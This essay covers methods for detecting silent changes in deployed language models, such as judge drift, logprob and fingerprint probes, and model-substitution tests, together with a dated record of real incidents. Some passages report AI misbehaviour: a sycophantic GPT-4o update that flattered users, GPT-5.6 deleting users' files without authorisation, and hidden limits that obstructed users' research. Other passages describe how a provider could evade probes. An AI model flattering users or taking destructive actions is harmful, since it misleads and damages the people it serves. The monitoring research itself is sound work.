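A judge might also change on only one topic. Li pools the anchors across topics to save calls and accepts that this makes such changes harder to detect. But the main monitor is split by topic, so if the judge became stricter only about code, the main alarm could easily go off before the anchor alarm, and the verdict would wrongly be "system".

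A "system" verdict means only that the judge didn't cause the change in scores, because Li's definition of system drift includes any change in the incoming items. If users start asking harder questions within a topic, for example, scores can fall even though neither the product nor the anchors' scores have changed.

New kinds of questions can make a judge less accurate even if the judge hasn't changed. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the people it stands in for, including losses that come only from a change in the cases. Old anchors can't reveal those losses, because the judge still scores them as it did before. The anchors' human scores also become outdated if the company's idea of a good answer changes. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time, but resetting the baseline makes any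 small, undetected change in the judge part of the new baseline.

Netflix uses fresh labels instead. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short texts about why a member might like a show. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 new texts. An alert follows if a judge's agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, either overall or on newly added titles. This covers new material and current standards, but a change just after one sample can't be detected until people have rated the next week's sample. The five-week trial produced no alerts, so it didn't measure a detection delay.

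## Repeated probes sent to a model from outside

Researchers and customers who can't see a provider's logs can monitor its endpoint with probes. Hourly probes would add only 30 minutes on average to the detection delay, but few people will pay for an expensive probe every hour, so the price of a probe largely determines how long a change goes unnoticed.

### Re-running a benchmark

The simplest approach is to give the model the same test at two different times. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that performance on some tasks could get substantially worse between March and June of that year. But the comparison took thousands of queries and, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, it covered versions that were publicly known to be different,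 so it measured known changes and didn't have to detect an unknown one.

DailyBench, a volunteer project that stopped after 40 days, tried to run benchmarks continuously. It cost $5 a day, or 25 cents a run, so hourly runs on its five models would have cost $30 a day.

Benchmarks also miss subtle changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several models with their quantized versions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% after quantization. Scores for the same model varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, so a single re-run could easily miss that gap. On a set of hard science questions, the quantized version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%.

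### Comparing the text itself

Marking an answer right or wrong throws away most of what the model wrote. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues used on 31 Llama endpoints, keeps more of it. The tester collects two batches of answers to the same prompts and counts, for any two answers to a prompt, the positions at which their tokens match. The test statistic is

(average matches within batch 1) + (average matches within batch 2) − 2 × (average matches between batches)

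Suppose answers from the same batch match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different batches match at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. A permutation test checks whether 6 is unusually large by pooling the two batches, splitting the pool at random many times and recalculating the statistic for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give 6 or more, the difference between the batches is statistically significant.

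Cai and colleagues found that this test detected quantization in three smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on two models with 70 billion parameters when every answer came from the quantized version. When only 20% of answers did, the test flagged a change about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an unchanged model.

Model Equality Testing also reacts to differences that a buyer might not mind. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a provider's system prompt to the correct model, and the test rejected it 67% of the time. Their own test, which records which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, rejected it 7% of the time. They count these rejections as false positives because they want to know whether the provider serves the model it advertises. The 67% is not a false-positive rate for somebody comparing an endpoint with its own past,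 because an old system prompt affects both batches equally and a new one is a real behavioural change.

### One token and its probabilities

Some endpoints return each token with the logarithms of the few largest next-token probabilities (log probabilities, or logprobs). Twenty logprobs directly describe a good part of the distribution, whereas the token is a single draw from it.

Chauvin and colleagues built logprob tracking on this. Their test has four steps:

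1. Send the prompt "x" ten times in each of two periods, asking for one token of output and its logprobs.
2. Average each token's logprob separately for each period. If a reply leaves out a token that other replies include, use the lowest logprob in that reply, since the missing one can't be higher.
3. Calculate *S*, the average over all tokens of the absolute difference between the two periods' averages.
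4. Use a permutation test to judge whether *S* is larger than chance would produce.

The averages are necessary because logprobs fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, partly because of other requests in the batch and partly because successive requests may reach different GPUs. A test for exact equality would therefore constantly raise false alarms. Temperature doesn't cause these fluctuations, since it only affects how tokens are sampled after the logprobs are computed.

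Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout the network, so they leave traces even in answers unrelated to their purpose. This is why a prompt as simple as the letter "x" can reveal such a change. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

This gives logprob tracking an advantage over tests of behaviour such as the one by Richter and colleagues. A backdoor might never show in a sample of ordinary answers, but training it into the model could still shift the logprobs after "x". The logprob study didn't include a backdoor, so this is a plausible inference rather than a finding.

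### How small a change the test can find

To compare methods on small changes, Chauvin's team built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Each kind of alteration comes in steps that double in size; fine-tuning, for example, runs from 1 training example to 512. The team applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and ran 1,000 tests on each of the 290 resulting variants.

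The comparison methods were Model Equality Testing with 25 prompts and a benchmark re-run with 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The table gives each method's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen test of a changed model scores higher than one of an unchanged model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Published cost per year | Cost with ten new samples every hour |
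|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 | $1.40 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 | $3,320 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 | $1,460 |

The published costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. They cover one sample of each prompt per hour, but every test compares ten samples with ten others, so at $0.14 a year, a new set of ten takes ten hours to collect. The last column shows the cost of collecting a new set every hour, which is ten times the published cost. Logprob tracking is still about a thousand times cheaper than Model Equality Testing.

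Logprob tracking's advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain, since the two intervals overlap widely. The difference is clearer for small changes. If detection requires an AUC of 0.9, logprob tracking could detect the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% of the weights to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. In one of the models, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

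AUC is also a poor guide to performance at the low false-alarm rates that hourly monitoring requires. One false alarm a year per endpoint is a rate of 1 in 8,760 tests, and 1,000 tests on each unchanged model are too few to measure a rate that low. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce four or five false alarms a day across 189 endpoints.

### Watching 189 endpoints every hour

The field study used a different rule from the laboratory tests. Each hour, it compared the latest 24 samples from an endpoint with the 24 before them. It flagged a change if *S* was above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 values. The second condition was meant to prevent false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy.

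The two windows determine the delay. Suppose a change shifts the average logprob by Δ. After *m* hours, *m* of the 24 samples in the newer window come from the changed system, so

*S* ≈ Δ × *m*/24

and *S* reaches 1.0 after 24/Δ hours. A shift of 4 takes 6 hours, a shift of 2 takes 12, and one just above 1 takes nearly the full 24. A shift below 1 never triggers the alarm, because after 24 hours the changed samples start to enter the older window too, and *S* falls again.

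A shift of 1 is large, because it means the probabilities of the listed tokens have changed by a typical factor of 2.7. The field study therefore couldn't have detected a single step of fine-tuning, although the same statistic could detect one in the laboratory.

The condition on standard deviations could make the rule even less sensitive if the running average and standard deviation included the hours since the change, because the rising values of *S* would soon inflate both. An alarm would then be possible only in the first three hours, and would require a shift of about 8. A live monitor should calculate both from an earlier period. CUSUM, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement, would also let evidence of smaller shifts build up for longer than a day.

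The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at 7 of the 10 providers. All but three involved models with published weights. Fireworks had 9 in 4.1 years of observation, summed across its endpoints, and OpenAI had none in 6.9 years.

The study couldn't measure how long it took to detect changes, because nobody outside the providers knew when a change had begun or whether there had been one, and the providers that the team asked gave no details. For the same reason, the lack of flags for OpenAI could mean that its models were stable or that the study missed changes. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, but with 37 flags over 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, it was at most about one per endpoint every 14 months on average.

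### Inputs on which two tokens tie

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs only the output tokens and uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token.

A model gives each possible token a raw score, or logit. With two leading tokens whose logits differ by *g*, the leader's probability at temperature *T* is

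*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

If the tokens tie, *g* is zero and each has a 50% chance at any temperature. A tiny change to the model might then raise one logit by 0.01.

| Temperature | Leader's share after the change | Evidence per answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 0.0000125 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

At the lowest temperature, ten answers provide about 7 nats of evidence, roughly enough to trigger an alarm at an average run length (ARL) of 1,000. At a temperature of 1, the same change is almost undetectable.

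The paper proves a general version of this. For two tokens, its measure of how easily a test can detect a small change comes down to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*d*/*T*)²

where *d* is the change in the gap between the logits. With a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at ¼ while 1/*T*² grows without limit. Without one, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, which outweighs the growth of 1/*T*², so the measure goes to zero. Low temperature makes a border input extremely sensitive and an ordinary prompt useless.

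Exact ties between logits are common, although in theory they should almost never happen because logits can take any value. Chauvin's team attributes the ties to rounding and to random variation between identical requests.

In the first stage of the method, the tester sends many random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer, which are called border inputs. A prompt for which two tokens are equally likely passes this check 75% of the time. The tester then sends each border input 50 times and records the answers as a reference. In the second stage, the tester sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference.

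The experiments calculate a distance between the old and new shares of each token and average it over the five inputs. If every tie in the model has broken, all five inputs give three identical answers in every check, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. The simplest rule, raising the alarm if any token appeared on only one side of the comparison, would give a false alarm in 76% of checks with five inputs, because three draws from an even tie are all the same 25% of the time.

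On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best rival without logprobs, a version of Model Equality Testing at zero temperature, cost $67 and reached 0.88. The claim that border inputs cost one-thirtieth as much is based on this comparison. The $2.20 covers all 15 requests every hour, so the comparable figure for logprob tracking is $1.40.

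### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

The team searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. It found at least one on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts. That rose to 78% when it tried 2,000 prompts and included models that have to reason before they answer. Two endpoints didn't show their reasoning, so the team couldn't see the first token.

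The monitoring took place earlier and on a smaller scale. Of 93 endpoints, 53 had border inputs, and the team checked those once a day for 23 days, finding eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry recording that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. This is better confirmation than the logprob study obtained, but it covers only one of the eight changes.

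Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the logprob study. The method may be more sensitive, it may raise more false alarms, or these endpoints may have changed more often. The analysis also required the distance to stay low for four days and then high for another four. This rule filters out brief disturbances, but a live monitor using it couldn't confirm a change in less than four days. Hourly probes, which would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, wouldn't shorten that wait.

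### Fingerprints with a measured delay

A border input usually stops being one when the model changes, so the tester may have to search again after every alarm. Stability Monitor, from Leshin's team, avoids this by sending the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. It makes 800 short requests, usually in under ten minutes, and embeds the first token of each answer. These embeddings form the endpoint's fingerprint. A permutation test compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, and the system combines the results over time using e-values, the single-test counterpart of the betting accounts described earlier. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

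In the controlled tests, unlike in either of Chauvin's field studies, the team knew when each change began. It hosted small models, took a fingerprint every hour and then, without adjusting the monitor, introduced a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, quantization or a lower temperature. The next fingerprint triggered an alarm for every change except the lower temperature. The monitor took 18 fingerprints, or about 18 hours, to detect that drop from 0.7 to 0.6.

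Leshin and colleagues report no false alarms, but they ran few tests. They also introduced each change after only a few fingerprints of the unchanged model, so the results don't show whether months of stability would delay the alarm, as happens with a single betting account.

In live use, the provider Parasail confirmed the cause of one alarm, saying it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Nearly every fingerprint of one model served by another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm in November 2025. There may be no useful answer to when an endpoint like that changed.

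*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only five questions, each asking the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have stable and distinctive preferences, even when told to choose at random. The test collects 50 answers to each question and compares them with 1,000 stored answers. The study covered 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The team tried different numbers of requests on four of them, and with 250 requests the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

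That figure mostly reflects large changes, in which one whole model replaced another. Fifteen of every sixteen comparisons involved such a replacement, so a 5% false-alarm rate would lower the score by only 0.3 points. At that rate, hourly checks would produce a false alarm every 20 hours on average. Each check costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents, or $26 to $420 a year when run hourly.

### Changes that reach only some requests

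All these methods are less sensitive when a change affects only part of the traffic, as some real faults do, because unaffected responses dilute it. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, the shift in that server's responses would have to exceed 6 for the field study's rule to detect it. A tester whose requests always reach healthy servers would not detect the fault at all.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where a provider secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It examines each answer separately instead of averaging. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model, measures how unlikely each answer is under that model, and adjusts for the batch's overall temperature. The tester then counts the answers that are still very unlikely after the adjustment. The alarm threshold allows for the different settings that honest providers use.

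With 200 requests and 10% of answers from a substitute, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Model Equality Testing, calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected it in the main comparison. The first method's results depend heavily on how the substitute runs. With providers' default settings, it detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when the model came from one provider, but never when it came from Qwen's own developer. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude.

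A check costs less than 16 cents in requests, so daily use is affordable. But the highest false alarm rate on an honest endpoint was 6.9%, so a daily check there would give a false alarm about every two weeks.

### An alarm without an explanation

An alarm from any of these probes doesn't show what changed or whether the change did any harm. A new GPU and a new model can both shift the logprobs after "x". Miao and colleagues concede that their test alone can't distinguish a different model from an added search tool or other changes in the serving system. Chauvin's team responds that logprob tracking should be a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation. That seems right, but the time needed to learn whether a change matters then includes the investigation, which may well require running the expensive benchmark.

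Checking only the first token can also miss some changes. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without changing how answers begin. Chauvin's team considers such changes rare because most realistic modifications should affect the first token. TinyChange supports this only for changes to the weights, since it contains no edited system prompts, routing faults or changes in answer length.

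### When the provider gets in the way

Providers can make probing harder without meaning to hide anything. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. At the study's prices, this would make each logprob probe about 12 times as expensive, but hourly probing would still cost only $1.70 a year. If an endpoint stopped returning logprobs, the method would no longer work there.

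A dishonest provider could instead recognise the probe and send it to the original model. The letter "x" arriving every hour is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues respond that treating probes differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A provider could also store old logprobs and replay them, but storing them for every possible prompt would take too much memory. If it stored them only for short prompts, testers could switch to longer ones, which cost more.

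The argument from reputation is persuasive for a large company but much less so for an anonymous reseller. *KBF* (2026) offers a more practical defence, using probes that resemble ordinary questions and are easy to replace. The probes ask about obscure facts, on which the genuine model answers consistently and cheaper models are often wrong. In tests on 16 endpoints, they detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money and raised no false alarms on the genuine models. Replacing the questions makes monitoring over time harder, though, because each new set needs a baseline from a trusted copy of the model.

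Evasion matters little for accidental faults, since a provider that doesn't know about a fault has no reason to hide it. Against a provider determined to cheat, Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model it is running. This hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load in their test, but the provider has to agree to install it.

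## How long user reports and internal telemetry took in real incidents

Outside testers who probe an endpoint rarely learn when a change began, but the company that made the change can check its deployment logs. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have released enough dates to calculate how long detection took in some real incidents. In most of these, users noticed the problem before the company's own measurements showed it.

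### Eleven dated changes

In the table, "confirmation" is when the company accepted that something was wrong, and a dash marks a stage with no separate date. The figures in brackets are the number of days from onset to fix. The dates come from the companies, except those for the Codex start-up fault and the first file deletion.

| Change | Onset | First signal | Confirmation | Fix | What revealed it |
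|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Apr 24, 2025 | Before launch (testers' unease) | Apr 27 | Apr 28–29 (4–5) | User feedback and usage data |
| Grok follows outdated instructions | Jul 7, 2025 | – | Jul 8 | Jul 8, bot switched off (0.7) | – |
| Claude routing fault | Aug 5, 2025 | Early Aug | By Sep 4 | Sep 4 (30) | User reports |
| Claude output corruption | Aug 25, 2025 | Late Aug | By Aug 28 (Opus 4.1), by Sep 2 (Sonnet 4) | Aug 28 (2.4), Sep 2 (8) | Inquiry prompted by user reports |
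| Claude token-selection fault | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | – | By Sep 4 (Haiku 3.5), by Sep 12 (Opus 3) | Sep 4 (9–10), Sep 12 (17–18) | The same inquiry, then more user reports |
| Codex start-up fault | Oct 1, 2025 | – | Jan 8–9, 2026 | Jan 9 (100) | An outside developer |
| Claude Code harness fault | Jan 26, 2026 | – | Jan 28 | Jan 28 (2) | – |
| Claude Code lower default effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Soon after | Deliberate change | Apr 7 (34) | User complaints |
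| Claude Code caching bug | Mar 26, 2026 | – | By Apr 10 | Apr 10 (15) | User reports |
| Claude Code length limit | Apr 16, 2026 | – | By Apr 20 | Apr 20 (4) | A wider set of evaluations |
| GPT-5.6 deletes files | Jul 9, 2026 | Jul 10 | Jul 16 | Safeguards announced in July | Users' public posts |

### A change that everyone received

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which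 took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also had evidence before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new GPT-4o to a small group of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences and usage with those of users who kept the old version. But the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

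OpenAI's A/B test detected a difference between the versions, but its metrics counted the difference as an improvement. A/B testing is normally a strong design, because both groups use the product during the same days and a shift in what people ask affects them equally. However, OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test measured much the same signal that the training had increased. A longer test with more users would probably just have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

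After the launch, users provided evidence that the averages had hidden. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that people shared screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote. One person on Reddit said that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and anyone who doubted a screenshot could check by typing something similar.

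The Grok incident was shorter still. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update restored outdated instructions to the system, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. About half of those hours fell at night in California. Because the 16 hours run from onset to containment, detection must have taken less time.

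### Three Claude faults at once

Anthropic needed a month to fix the first of three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025. On August 5, a routing error began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8%. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but the rollout to Amazon's Bedrock platform took until September 18, 44 days after the error began.

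Two other faults began in late August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers, so someone writing in English might get a Thai word mid-sentence, or code with obvious syntax errors. Then an update to the code that picks each token exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

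Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, roughly three weeks after the routing fault began, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change because such changes were standard.

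Anthropic's own tests missed the damage. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer won't record a mistake Claude has corrected. Privacy rules also slowed the engineers by limiting their access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported as feedback. A thumbs-down click signalled a problem and also made the conversation easier for an engineer to examine.

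The three faults also made one another harder to diagnose, because they caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates and the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. After removing the faulty code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4, Anthropic noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and it removed the code there on September 12. It also removed the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model.

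Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached a wrong server would probably stay on it for the rest of the conversation. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. A monitor that compared answers by server type could have avoided most of the dilution caused by averaging across all servers.

One part of the trouble, the degradation of Opus 4.1, ended sooner. It lasted 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28, according to a status notice quoted by Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models. The cause given in the notice was new software for running the model, which Anthropic rolled back. The postmortem gives the same dates for output corruption on Opus 4.1, so this was presumably the same fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

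Stray Thai characters in English answers should be among the easiest faults to detect automatically, because they almost never appear in normal operation. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which should help detect faults, such as the routing error, that don't exist on a test server.

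### Builds that customers didn't have

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The one most like an ordinary software bug arrived on March 26. It was meant to make resuming a session after an hour's break cheaper by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but the software mistakenly kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

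This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so short tests in new sessions would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, at least half of the 15 days between onset and fix.

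By deleting the reasoning, the bug stopped the system from reusing stored input, which caused cache misses that Anthropic could count. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reported hitting their usage limits sooner. An alarm on the rate of cache misses in resumed sessions might well have gone off earlier than one based on complaints about forgetfulness.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Staff had tested it for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. During the investigation, they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on April 20. Detection was harder than the four-day delay suggests, because weeks of testing had missed the problem and the company was by then looking for faults.

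Employees can't report faults that their version doesn't have, so Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use exactly the version customers get. OpenAI had taken the same step for its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025.

An earlier fault in Claude Code's harness (the software around the model) lasted only two days. A member of the product team wrote on Hacker News that it appeared on January 26, 2026, and that the team rolled it back on January 28. The discussion was about an outside benchmark that tested Claude Code every day. A co-author of SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks, objected that the daily benchmark ran only 50 tasks, once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times. With 50 tasks, chance alone can give the daily score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With 300 tasks run five times, this falls to about 1.3, so a loss of 3 points that would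 be lost in the noise of the 50-task benchmark would show up within a few days.

### Complaints that the metrics didn't match

Codex users began to complain in growing numbers around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched its GPT-5-Codex model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed a problem. In late October, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to spend a week thinking up possible causes and testing them one by one.

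OpenAI found no single large fault in Codex, but it did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed from service. Codex also lost accuracy each time it summarised a long conversation to free up space, and this was happening in more and more sessions. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in token selection made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools, so part of what they experienced as decline may have come from a change in inputs, which isn't strictly a behavioural change.

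The most useful improvement was to the feedback command, which now let engineers trace a complaint to the conversation and the hardware that had handled it. The team began sorting more than 100 reports a day. With this information attached, a complaint that "Codex feels worse" can be evidence about a particular slice of traffic rather than one more entry in a noisy total.

The inquiry still missed at least one fault, according to the developer who found it. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch) begins its timeline with a security measure that OpenAI added to the program's start-up code and first released on October 1, 2025. The developer reported the cause, with benchmarks, 99 days later, on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day. OpenAI's engineers had compared every release from version 0.40 onwards, including the faulty 0.43, and found equal performance. Perhaps the fault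 affected only certain users' machines, which a company's test servers wouldn't resemble.

### Changes that the company already knew about

In the first of the three Claude Code changes in spring 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default "effort", which controls how long Claude reasons before it acts, from high to medium on March 4. At high effort, the program sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and a message in the product explained the change. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the decision, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic knew about the change from the start, so the 34 days are the time it took to reverse the decision, not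 a detection time.

A known change can also delay the discovery of an unknown one, because every complaint can be attributed to the known change. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered critics by pointing to the new effort setting. On April 23, Anthropic acknowledged three separate missteps (Fortune, 2026). Before then, the caching bug had been active for 15 days, and complaints from the users it affected had arrived alongside those from people who simply disliked medium effort.

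According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had gone from reading files before changing them to editing them straight away. The blog Rentier Digital dates her post to April 2, eight days before Anthropic fixed the caching bug. Cherny replied that she was probably misreading part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden some of the reasoning from view without reducing it. InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported closely fit Anthropic's three causes, although the company hasn't confirmed every claim. In her data, the shift began in late February, before any of the three changes, so Anthropic's account may be incomplete.

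In a milder case, OpenAI measured a change early but explained it only after a later model made it more obvious. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to check for the words "goblin" and "gremlin". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't look alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis split the traffic by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per answer in the rest of the traffic.

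OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward that favoured metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. Because the diagnosis was slow, OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the root cause, and that model also mentioned goblins too often, though the defect was harmless.

When a company deliberately changes a model, the delay that matters to users is how long the company takes to tell them. In June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited how its new Fable 5 model handled some questions about language-model research, to stop people from using it to build other AI models. Users noticed that something was obstructing their work, and the company withdrew the hidden limits on June 10, two days after introducing them, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura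 un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it would tell users in future when it blocked or redirected a request.

OpenAI was more open in October 2026, when it updated the GPT-6 Luna model in the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. On the same day, it published test results showing that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of its measures, as Infobae reports. The score on a set of mental-health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's was similar, the drop is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. Users who read the results knew about the decline on the day it began. But OpenAI's announcement did not compare how much the two versions flatter people, although the update was meant to reduce flattery.

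### Days or weeks

The changes that reached everyone at full strength, in GPT-4o and Grok, ended within days. The Claude routing fault and the caching bug, which reached only some requests or sessions, lasted 30 and 15 days. Dilution affects complaint counts just as it affects average scores. Suppose a service normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100, and a fault makes the people it reaches ten times as likely to complain. If it reaches 0.8% of users, the total rises to about 1,070, well within the usual range. At 16% it rises to 2,440, and at 100% to 10,000.

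Agreement among users probably matters as much as their number. When everyone has the same faulty version, other users can reproduce a reported problem and confirm it. During the Claude faults, many people still had normal service and could disagree with users who complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory.

A rare fault can still surface quickly if one case is unmistakable. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, dates the first case of mass file deletion to July 10. The investor Matt Shumer said the model had erased almost all the files on his Mac. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that an engineer who had blamed Shumer's loss on careless permissions lost a production database the same way a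 few days later.

In a July 16 statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said the problem arose mostly when users gave the coding agent full access to their computer without a sandbox. The model tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to create a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* puts the number of cases at "a handful". So few cases could not have shown up as a change in an average, but users could see that their files were gone.

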